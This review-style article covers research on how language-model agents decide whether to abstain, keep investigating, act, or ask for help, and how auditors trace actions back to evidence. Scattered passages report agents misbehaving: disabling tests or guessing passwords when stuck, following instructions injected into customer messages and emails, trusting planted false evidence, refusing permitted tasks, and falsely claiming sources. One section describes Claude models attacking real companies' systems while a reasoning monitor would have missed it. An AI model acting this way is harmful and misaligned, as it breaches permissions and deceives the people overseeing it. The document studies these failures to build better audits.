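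The researchers then applied the threshold to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's score when the penalty was 10 or more. But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that always abstained would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues argue that models often have useful estimates of their own uncertainty and fail to act on them. On these questions, the estimates were also poor. GPT-4.1-mini's average confidence was 91%, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points.

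In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used 12 versions of small open models to test whether better estimates would be enough. The prompts stated a threshold t, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. In the *Answer or Abstain* (2026) version of this proposal, a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, the same ratio of loss to gain as 90 to 10.

Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 *lowered* abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, their decisions barely depended on the threshold, scoring 0.037 on a scale where following the rule perfectly scores 1. An agent that often abstains may therefore be responding to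 the wording of its instructions rather than to the risk.

Larger models do better on this point. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more when it was less confident and when its instructions set a higher confidence threshold for answering. Without an instructed threshold, it was more likely to answer than abstain unless its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be far too low a threshold when a mistake could do serious harm.

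### Asking for the facts that matter

Dong and colleagues tested their value-of-information rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives, such as a fixed confidence threshold, for each condition. The rule did worse when the penalty for each question was higher. In a mix of animal guessing and diagnosis with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule would do at least as well on average as never asking, so errors in the model's estimates probably led the rule to overvalue questions.

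*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures the value of each question with an optimisation program. Its 43 tasks include planning routes and staff rotas, and in each a simulated person knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. For each fact, the program computes how much the safest plan could still lose if the agent didn't know whether the fact held. If one plan is best either way, the loss is zero.

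In one task with two vehicles, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, while vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline sounds just as important but doesn't change it. A fact's value also depends on what else the agent knows. Not knowing vehicle 1's deadline could lose the agent 0.353 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if it has only its records, but 0.007 if it knows all the other hidden facts. Knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides has no value if the agent has only its records, but a value of 0.141 if it knows the other hidden facts.

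Four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could ask questions before submitting a plan. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of the tasks, compared with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the matching facts that didn't matter. This small preference for relevant facts disappeared on most of the larger tasks.

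The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the program computes the value of each hidden fact using its contents, which the agent can't see. Even an ideal agent would ask some questions that turned out not to matter. But that can't explain most of the bad plans. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task on those larger problems and still learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

### Stopping when the evidence is in

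An agent can also investigate for too long. In a different paper titled *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that were blocked by an obstacle in the environment, such as a read-only folder. For each kind of obstacle, they specified what an agent had to observe before it could conclude that it was stuck. They then ran the same tasks again with a tool for handing the problem to a human. The table covers obstacles that only outside help could remove.

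| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that collected sufficient evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Average step at which the evidence became sufficient | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average number of tool calls after that | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued until they hit a limit, usually 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Every unsafe request that Chen and colleagues detected on these tasks, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. The tool for handing a problem over came with instructions to use it for persistent obstacles, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tool itself contributed. In ten runs with temporary faults, agents used it when another attempt would have worked.

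Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, found a similar gap in agents answering questions with a search tool that sometimes failed. When asked, the agents recognised 97–100% of a failing tool's results as useless. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point, though it got 114 right when forced to answer.

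Telling the smaller models their step limit made them answer, but mostly on the last step. When the researchers doubled the limit from eight steps to sixteen, the answers moved from the eighth step to the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy on the failing tool, so the models were responding to the deadline rather than the evidence. A simple rule in the surrounding software worked better. After five consecutive results that the agent judged useless, the software allowed it only to answer. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate across working and failing tools from 50% to 60%.

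Other agents stop too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites the SeekBench benchmark, on which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. A general instruction to search more or to search less would therefore help some agents and harm others.

### Actions that change the world

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflict between two records, that determines whether the agent should act. An agent must get both tasks in a pair right to score, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and deciding at random whether to act scores at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks that called for action and 59% of those that called for restraint.

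An agent should be more cautious when its action can't be undone, but the models refused or asked for clarification 63% of the time when a task would change something and 62% of the time when it would only produce a report. This is only a rough test, since the two groups contain different tasks and some changes are easy to undo. Individual runs give clearer evidence. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Checking the instructions first would have taken little effort and left the customer with a seat.

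In the tasks where the problem appeared only during the run, the agent had already seen the relevant evidence in 74% of the cases where it failed to hold back, so more searching would not have helped in those cases. A designer can specify which facts the agent must establish before it acts, rather than relying on the agent's judgement. The benchmark SafeActBench does this with fixed lists of required evidence.

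## Whether the required evidence was in place before the action

With a fixed list of required evidence, an auditor can check from the record of a run whether the agent knew enough to act. Lin and colleagues, who published SafeActBench in October 2026, provide the most direct test of this kind for agents built on language models. They separate tool calls that only gather information from *consequential actions*, which change something outside the agent, such as issuing a refund or sending a document. For each consequential action a, the designer writes a list R(a) of required evidence. Then

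a is supported ⟺ every requirement in R(a) was established before a.

A requirement counts as established if the task description or an observation made before the action provided valid evidence for it. Evidence that appears only after the action does not count.

### A correct refund without support

Suppose a customer wants a refund for charge C2. Before issuing it, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund, and matches the requested amount. Instead, the agent looks up another charge, C1, finds that it is an eligible duplicate charge for $49.99, and refunds $49.99 on C2. By luck, C2 is also an eligible duplicate for $49.99. The tool, charge and amount are all correct, the rule permits the refund, and the payment goes through. The refund is still unsupported, because the agent had seen no evidence about C2.

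This matters because if C2 had been an ordinary charge, the agent would have seen the same things and could still have refunded it. The criterion is closely related to the idea of a sufficient reason. If the list is complete, the facts on it, unlike facts about C1, guarantee that the rule permits a refund of C2, so they are a sufficient reason for "the rule permits this refund". The criterion also requires the agent to have these facts before it acts. If an agent looks up C2 a minute after refunding it, its record will contain all the right facts, but the refund was unsupported when the agent made it.

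Declining to act has to meet a similar standard. An agent that immediately refuses a bad request does no harm, but it hasn't found out why the request is bad, and it might have refused a good one too. Lin and colleagues therefore require *investigated non-action*, in which the agent completes the relevant investigation and then stops without changing anything. If evidence is missing but still obtainable, the agent has reason to keep looking. If a condition remains unmet or unresolved after that, the agent should stop.

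Actions can also supply evidence for later actions. If a refund returns the identifier R42 and the agent then has to notify the customer, the notification must contain R42. If a tool's reply doesn't confirm that a change took effect, the agent must observe the new state before relying on the change.

### SafeActBench

The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart-home control. They fall under five protocols.

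| Protocol | Cases | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 86 | Decide whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action |
| V0 | 175 | Complete the investigation and take no consequential action |
| V1 | 131 | Establish the evidence, then take exactly one correct action |
| V2 | 132 | Carry out a chain of actions, using the actual results of earlier ones |
| V3 | 132 | Carry out actions with branching dependencies, in any valid order |

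The agent is given the task and the tools but not the list of requirements. Cases in the last four protocols require about six or seven specific look-ups on average, and one case requires 17. An *evidence ledger* stores each fact with the observation it came from and what the fact describes. A program then replays the run and checks every action against the ledger, without using the model's reasoning or another model's judgment. Agents may do the look-ups in any order and do extra ones, but the whole case fails if one requirement is missing or one argument is wrong.

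Lin and colleagues ran each of five models in two *harnesses*, programs that run a model in a loop and carry out its tool calls. The table gives the percentage of cases each model passed in its associated harness, averaged over three runs.

| Model and harness | Legacy | V0 | V1 | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.7 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 96.5 | 65.7 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 64.4 |
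| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 96.5 | 49.1 | 61.1 | 65.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, Qwen Code | 91.9 | 72.6 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |
| GLM-5.2, ZCode | 97.7 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 12.1 | 34.1 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score, but it scored 97.7% on static judgments and only 60.3% on single actions. GLM-5.2 matched it on static judgments but did far worse on single actions, so testing judgment alone would not have revealed the difference between them.

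The cause of the drop is less clear. Different cases can't be the whole explanation, because Lin and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 the same 100 V1 cases in both forms. The models judged 95–99% correctly when given complete evidence and a proposed action, but passed only 28–52% when they had to find the evidence and act. A further control used 33 tasks, each in three versions, with a valid action, a wrong argument or a missing record. The agents looked up the evidence themselves but received the proposed action, and only their decision counted. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code got 94.9% right, against 100% with the evidence supplied. So agents can usually judge a proposed action correctly when they look up the evidence themselves. They do much worse when they must construct the action and are also marked down for missing evidence, but the experiments don't separate the effects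 of those two changes.

### Where the runs went wrong

Most of the problems arose during the investigation before the action. In the single-action cases where an agent did act, it made its first attempt before the evidence was complete 37–67% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the evidence was complete, the first attempt succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten configurations, and always for Claude Opus 5. Forcing agents to finish investigating might not raise their success rate to 93%, though, because they may finish more often on the easier cases.

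In the V0 cases, agents stopped before completing the investigation in 22–63% of runs. These runs fail the benchmark even though nothing bad happened, so a low V0 score does not show how often agents behaved dangerously.

Making an agent more hesitant doesn't fix this. GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of the single-action runs in ZCode and 29% in Inspect, the harness that all five models shared. But it took no action in 1% of the runs in ZCode and 37% in Inspect, so its overall failure rate barely changed.

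Lin and colleagues also tried having the agent draw up something like its own list. Before acting, it had to name the questions whose answers could change its decision, choose look-ups to answer them, and cite its evidence. On the four interactive protocols, Qwen3.8-Flash rose from 62.1% to 73.7%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 62.6% to 53.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 52.7% to 74.0% on single actions but fell from 64.4% to 32.6% on branching workflows, though fewer completed runs may have contributed to that drop. A second version, which collected much of the evidence automatically, helped all ten configurations. Most gained about a point or less, but GLM-5.2 in ZCode gained 16 points.

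### Taking the evidence away

The researchers tested whether agents respond to the evidence they retrieve by making one decisive record unavailable in 43 single-action cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash acted less often than when the record was available, but each still acted in 20 to 23 of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have returned the record. This suggests that failing to look was rarely the problem, although they may not have asked for the exact record or noticed it was missing before they acted.

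For 22 of the cases, the researchers also altered a record so that it contradicted a requirement. Agents' action rates then fell by 55–70 percentage points, compared with 37–45 points when the record was missing. These ranges aren't directly comparable because they cover different cases. On matched cases in the Inspect harness, action rates fell by nearly the same amount whether the record contradicted the requirement or was missing.

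Three variations on the missing-record cases changed only what the agent was told. The table shows how many of the 43 cases ended in an action.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record missing | 23 | 20 | 23 |
| With a warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| With the relevant tool responses laid out | 18 | 14 | 13 |
| With the requester's assurance that the record is satisfactory | 6 | 10 | 6 |

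The requester's assurance reduced agents' willingness to act more than any other change did. The claim may have drawn attention to the missing record or looked like an attempt at manipulation, but the experiment doesn't show which. The general warning, which a cautious designer would probably try first, made no clear difference.

### Skipped checks that did no visible harm

Benchmarks that compare only the final state of a database can't detect an unsupported action that turns out well. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such actions occur on an airline benchmark. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel a booking and says it was made that morning. The airline allows cancellation within 24 hours. If the customer is telling the truth, an agent that cancels without checking leaves the database in the same state as one that looked up the booking first.

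The method uses code that a language model generated from the airline's written policy, with one "guard" for each tool that changes something. For each call to one of these tools in a finished run, a program executes the tool's guard. Whenever the guard needs to look something up, the program searches the earlier part of the run for that look-up or another that gives the same information. If it finds neither and the run ended in the correct state, the call is a *near miss*.

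The researchers ran each agent about 200 times. Of the runs in which the agent changed anything, near misses made up 17.3% for GPT-5-chat, 14.4% for Kimi-K2.5, 14.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 12.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.6% for GPT-oss-120b and 8.4% for Qwen2.5-72b. The check agents skipped most often was whether a new flight was available before they moved a passenger onto it.

These percentages understate the problem because the denominator includes runs that failed for other reasons. Qwen2.5-72b failed 61% of its runs, so at most about 78 succeeded. Its 12 or so near misses are at least 15% of those successful runs, about twice the reported percentage.

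Systems built to enforce policies also allow some changes without the required look-ups. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, on a retail benchmark, 34.7% of the successful changes in passing runs lacked a required look-up under its own system, and 47.3% under an earlier system, PolicyGuard. These figures count individual calls, so they aren't comparable with the airline figures, which count runs. They measure only whether the look-ups happened, not whether the rest of the procedure was valid.

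The usual mistake is leaving a step out. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests agents against procedure manuals, attributes 76% of failed checks to missing calls and only 2% to calls in the wrong order. Tools often fail to catch such mistakes because, as *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains, many benchmark tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the policy forbids. On the airline tasks it studied, 78% of failures left the database wrong without any tool raising an error. An auditor can therefore use a success message to confirm that the action happened, but not that the agent had grounds for it.

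An agent needs the facts required to apply the rules as well as the rules themselves. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agents broke company policy in 95.3% of risky cases when they had not been given the policy, and still broke it in 40.7% when their instructions included the policy but they lacked those facts.

### Evidence that is out of date or false

An agent can also look something up and get a wrong answer. In *When Agents Overtrust Environmental Evidence*, Sheng, Wang and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents check a plausible claim before acting on it. In one illustration, a user asks an agent to upload a payment report to an address. A message in the environment says the address is obsolete and gives another. The original address still works, but the agent uploads the report to the new one.

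Every case in their benchmark includes a way to discover the truth. They tested 14 combinations of six models and five harnesses, running each combination five times on each of 55 cases. Agents ended up on the false path in 3,206 of 3,850 runs, or 83.3%. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, did so in 55.3% of its runs, and the worst, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, in 96.4%.

Even the best combination had very uneven results. It took the false path every time when choosing which billing ledger to use, but never when deciding on a database migration. In one migration run, it read a downloaded script, saw that running it would overwrite the decision, and checked the authoritative records first.

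Sheng and colleagues say that these rates come from a stress test. They used the results of each round of cases to design the next, which may have made later cases harder, and most tool outputs in ordinary work aren't misleading. A more general finding comes from the code of four open-source harnesses. All four could block an action that lacked permission, but none enforced a check on the evidence behind it.

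For an auditor, "the agent looked it up" is too weak a requirement. The list of required evidence also has to specify which source has authority over a fact and how recent the observation must be. Lin and colleagues' evaluator takes account of this. It rejected all 50 recorded runs in which they had replaced valid evidence with evidence that was stale or about the wrong thing.

### Models that explained the evidence away

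In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases where Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected. None of the instructions specified which systems were in scope.

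The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model described its surroundings as a simulation.

The model had evidence that it was not in a simulation. Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Otherwise, it treated the outputs as part of a simulation or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

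Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with the evidence edited. Stronger evidence that the target was real, introduced just before the model committed to the upload, raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

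The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was in scope because the test network could reach it and it shared a name with the fictional one. This is the same mistake as with C1 and C2, but with companies instead of charges, because permission to attack a fictional company doesn't cover a real company with the same name. The other, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It later realised its error and stopped, but in most replays it carried on.

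An obvious requirement here would be to establish that the target is part of the exercise, and none of the three models did so. But the instructions contained a false statement, and an agent can normally rely on its task description, so the models initially had some grounds for thinking that everything they could reach was simulated. Later observations undercut those grounds. An evaluator that recorded "this is a simulation" at the first step and never rechecked it would have approved the attack, so an auditor needs a way to withdraw a fact as well as record one.

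Anthropic first said in July that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, the company thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion, and it regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on its statements. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the reasoning. This is a good reason to audit the observations directly, as Lin and colleagues do. In simulated versions of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

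### Who writes the list

The criterion is only as reliable as R(a), the list of required evidence, which people must write themselves or have a model write. If the list is empty, every action counts as supported, and an agent can pay an ineligible claim and still pass if the list omits eligibility.

A list can also be too strict. Lin and colleagues' definition joins the requirements with "and", but the refund rule also contains an "or", because a manager's approval is enough by itself. If the designer lists "duplicate" and "eligible", a refund that a manager approved counts as unsupported. If the designer adds "approved" as a third item, the agent has to establish facts that it doesn't need. The list should instead have a single requirement that either ground can satisfy. A list should accept any minimal sufficient reason for permitting the action, so someone has to work out what those reasons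 are.

In Lin and colleagues' study, a second researcher reviewed every case. For 120 cases, two annotators reconstructed the requirements without seeing the official ones, and they agreed on 93% of judgments about whether a requirement was necessary. Reviewers also compared the evaluator's verdicts on 300 actions with their own and found that it had wrongly accepted three and wrongly rejected two. The reviewers and annotators all belonged to the research team, though, and their agreement doesn't show that the lists of requirements are complete. A date-handling error also made an early version of the evaluator reject four valid runs in which the agent had obtained the required facts by another route.

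Some of the scoring is strict in ways that have little to do with evidence. In one case, Claude Opus 5 had to assess a backdated refund for a subscription. It made both required look-ups, found no proof of cancellation and issued no refund, but it failed because it reported "block" instead of "defer". In another, it filed a compliance report correctly, archived the receipt and created a reminder. However, it had made 21 look-ups without reading one particular legal rule, so the system refused the closing step. The score is zero whether that omission was serious or a formality.

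Automatically written lists can include requirements that are impossible to meet or unnecessary. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rules for tool calls and then checks the rules. With one check switched off, the rules required a shop's customers to be authenticated before the agent could use the only two tools that could authenticate them. With another switched off, an airline's agent needed the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.

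A model that applies the list can be both too strict and too lenient. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as a verifier, rejected a customer's explicit confirmation because it wasn't the single word "yes". It also accepted an agent's unsupported claim that a flight existed, and the booking system then couldn't find it.

The choice of checker can greatly change the result. Rabinovich and colleagues labelled about 400 runs by hand and found near misses in 7% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs. A checker written by GPT-5.1-Codex flagged 17%, but most of these were false alarms. One written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched the labels exactly, so the researchers used it.

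Some disputes about a list of required evidence are about what is acceptable, not about the facts. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that searches a catalogue before fetching a product's description, under a contract that allows only a direct fetch. The description is correct and the search is probably harmless, but the process's owner has to decide whether the search was acceptable. The owner also has to decide how strong the evidence for each item must be to count as "established", a threshold similar to the one for when to stop investigating.

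### Available evidence and used evidence

Even a perfect list shows only what the agent had available. Lin and colleagues say that their records don't reveal what a model relied on internally. The badly built agent that pays whenever a message contains the word "duplicate" might routinely look up the right charge first and ignore the result. If the charge happened to be an eligible duplicate, the refund would still count as supported.

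A single run can't expose such an agent, but changing the record to "not a duplicate" can, because the agent would still pay. Information can also stay in the record while losing its effect. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier. An auditor would have found the reminder in the record in both cases.

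## Tracing an LLM agent's action back through its history

The scope reminder in Mythos 5's record lost much of its effect within three turns, so a list of what an agent has seen doesn't show what led it to act. *Attribution* means identifying the parts of an agent's history that contributed to an action or an outcome. Much of the early work dealt with failed runs, because developers wanted to know which step to fix.

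### Finding the step that went wrong

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In these systems, several agents take turns working on one question, for example by searching the web and comparing what they find. The task is to name the agent at fault and the step of its *decisive error*, a mistake whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several, the earliest counts. A decisive error is therefore a necessary fact behind the failure.

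The definition depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that correcting a harmless slip at step 2 would make a run succeed even if the mistake that ruined it came at step 5, because the adjustment would fix step 5 as well. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version in which the system continues on its own from the corrected step. The Who&When labels come from three experts, who spent 84 hours reading the logs and judging which mistake was decisive, rather than from either procedure. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

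Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same. A model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the benchmark's only hand-built system, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

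By October 2026 the highest reported step accuracy had risen to 52.7%, in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The method first maps which steps used the results of which earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects forward, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the number of films they share as five instead of six. The table contained the missing film, but the second agent left it out of the comparison, so the method identifies step 16 as the source of the error.

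Newer models alone don't explain the improvement. GLM-5.2, the model behind Deng and colleagues' best result, identified the right step only 17.9% of the time when they gave it the whole log at once. It was off by exactly one step in another 28.8% of runs, so it often found the right part of the log but missed the exact step.

Jin and colleagues trained a small network on the internal states of an open model as it read the log. The network found the right step in 45.4% of runs from the algorithm-built systems and 33.3% of runs from the hand-built one. Always blaming the first step would be right in 16% and 2% of runs, respectively. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how much every method outperforms such rules, which guess by position without reading the log.

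Scores are much higher on Who&When Pro, where researchers insert an error into a run at a step they choose. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on a sample of its text runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on a different sample after training on part of the benchmark. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that surface cues can reveal the inserted errors. In runs of one agent that plays text games, the written reasoning stops at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 58.8% and lost about 4 points. Jin and colleagues' score on Who&When Pro is hard to interpret without a similar test, though these results don't show that their network uses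 the same cue.

Naming one step can also be the wrong task, because several steps may contribute to a failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps. For instance, if an agent keeps sending the same unsuccessful query, every repeat after the first goes into the set.

### Drawing a step again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tests what a correction would have done by running the agent again, whereas a judge that reads a log only estimates it. In the main example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. In four steps, the agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and confirms it to the customer. The second step is to blame for the harmful refund because the agent made the decision there, and the third step only carried it out.

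The method treats the run as a structural causal model, in which each action depends on the history before it and on chance. To test step k, it does the following:

1. Restore the exact history that the agent had before step k.
2. Let the same model choose an action again, which may or may not match the original.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and score the outcome.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

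An early step can appear to affect the action even if it is irrelevant, because the agent also makes all its later choices again. Suppose the agent decides to issue a refund 40% of the time when it reads this message, and always carries out its decision.

| Step drawn again | Chance of the bad refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Decide to refund | 0.4 | −0.6 |
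| Issue the refund | 1 | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 1 | 0 |

The look-up appears to matter as much as the decision, but only because resampling it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here, that step is the decision, the last point at which choosing again could have kept the run from failing.

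More reruns can make the rule assign blame to the wrong step. Suppose the agent fails to carry out its decision 1% of the time. With enough reruns, that small effect becomes distinguishable from zero, and the rule moves the blame to the step that issued the refund. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

A more serious problem is that redrawing an action reveals nothing if the agent always makes the same choice. The badly built agent that refunds whenever a message contains "duplicate" would issue the refund in every rerun, so no step would show an effect. The auditor has to change the message to expose the flaw. Shah's system allows this too, since it can replace a tool's result, edit the history, force a particular action or swap the model. Anthropic ran tests of this kind when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident with edited evidence.

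Replays also need to reproduce the original action, but models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical inputs, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The system therefore reports how often a replay matches the original action. The demonstrations use simulated tools because a real refund would pay the customer again on every rerun.

### Two errors that cause a failure together

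Testing steps one at a time is unreliable when a failure requires two mistakes. Shah built an artificial three-step example in which the run fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The example's figures imply that each of those steps goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. The chance of failure then depends on which steps are kept fixed while the others are resampled.

| Steps held as they were | Chance of failure |
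|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| The first only | 0.3 |
| The second only | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

If the second mistake is held fixed, the first seems responsible for 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 of the failure. The same is true of the second, so together they account for 1.4, although holding both fixed raises the chance of failure by only 0.91. If the other step is allowed to vary, each mistake seems to add just 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the total of 0.42 is far too low. The point-of-commitment rule selects only the second mistake, because choosing again at that step would still have saved the run.

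The remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be held fixed. Two orders matter here. Holding the first step fixed before the second adds 0.21 to the chance of failure, and holding it fixed after the second adds 0.7, so the first step's share is (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455. The second step gets the same share, and the two add up to exactly 0.91.

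Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant third, with a total of 0.909. It also found the right step in another artificial example, where a single decision in the middle settled the outcome. These tests show that the estimates can match a known answer, but not how well the method works on long runs by real agents, where nobody knows the true shares. The computation also grows quickly with the number of steps. A ten-step run has more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the program samples some of them and stops at a set limit.

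Some of the combinations may also be impossible. Measuring the second step's share requires keeping that step fixed while changing the first. In a real run, this could mean making an agent refund a charge that it never looked up in the altered history. The model's behaviour after such a history may be weak evidence about the original run.

Equal shares don't show how two mistakes combined to cause a failure. Suppose that redrawn steps are never wrong. Each mistake then gets a share of 0.5, whether the failure needed both mistakes or either would have been enough. Correcting one mistake fixes the run in the first case, but the run still fails in the second, so a developer who sees only the shares can't tell how many mistakes need correcting.

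### Actions that need not be failures

All these methods start from a bad outcome, but an agent can reach an acceptable outcome for a poor reason. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about a delayed parcel and receives a refund. The customer is happy and no tool reports an error, but the agent gave the refund because of a stored memory that refunds earned high ratings.

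To find such influences, they divide the history into components, such as a user's message, a tool's result or a retrieved memory. They then show the components to the model one at a time, in order, and measure how likely the model is to take the action it actually took. A component's score is the gain in log-probability when it appears:

gain of Cᵢ = log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(action | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

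The order of the components affects which ones get credit. If two messages contain the same decisive fact, the first gets all the credit. If the action requires two facts together, the component that supplies the second fact gets it.

Within the high-scoring components, they score each sentence s in two ways:

Drop = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without s)

Hold = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | history)

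Qian and colleagues present Drop as a test of whether a sentence is necessary and Hold as a test of whether it is sufficient, and they rank sentences by the sum. Adding the two cancels the probability given the full history, which leaves

Drop + Hold = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | history without s)

The sum therefore compares the sentence with everything else and hides the original distinction. For example, an agent might pay 90% of the time when the refund rule permits it and 10% of the time otherwise.

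| Sentence | Full history | Without the sentence | Sentence alone | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A manager approved", when the charge is also an eligible duplicate | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "The charge is a duplicate", when it is eligible but no manager approved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.2 | −2.2 | 0 |

The approval and the duplicate both score zero, even though the approval is sufficient but not necessary and the duplicate is necessary but not sufficient, so an auditor should look at Drop and Hold separately.

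They tried the method on eight runs by Llama-3.1-70B, seven of which they designed themselves. Half were ordinary good behaviour, such as moving a delivery from the front door to the garage after a storm warning. The others went wrong in ways that caused no visible error:

- A financial adviser with instructions to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The most influential component was the user's report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself.
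- An assistant that was only supposed to read an email sent private data to a stranger. The most influential sentence was an instruction that an attacker had put in the email.
- A research assistant couldn't find a report, but wrote a training manual about it anyway. The main influence was the user's own description of the report, although the agent claimed to have found other sources.
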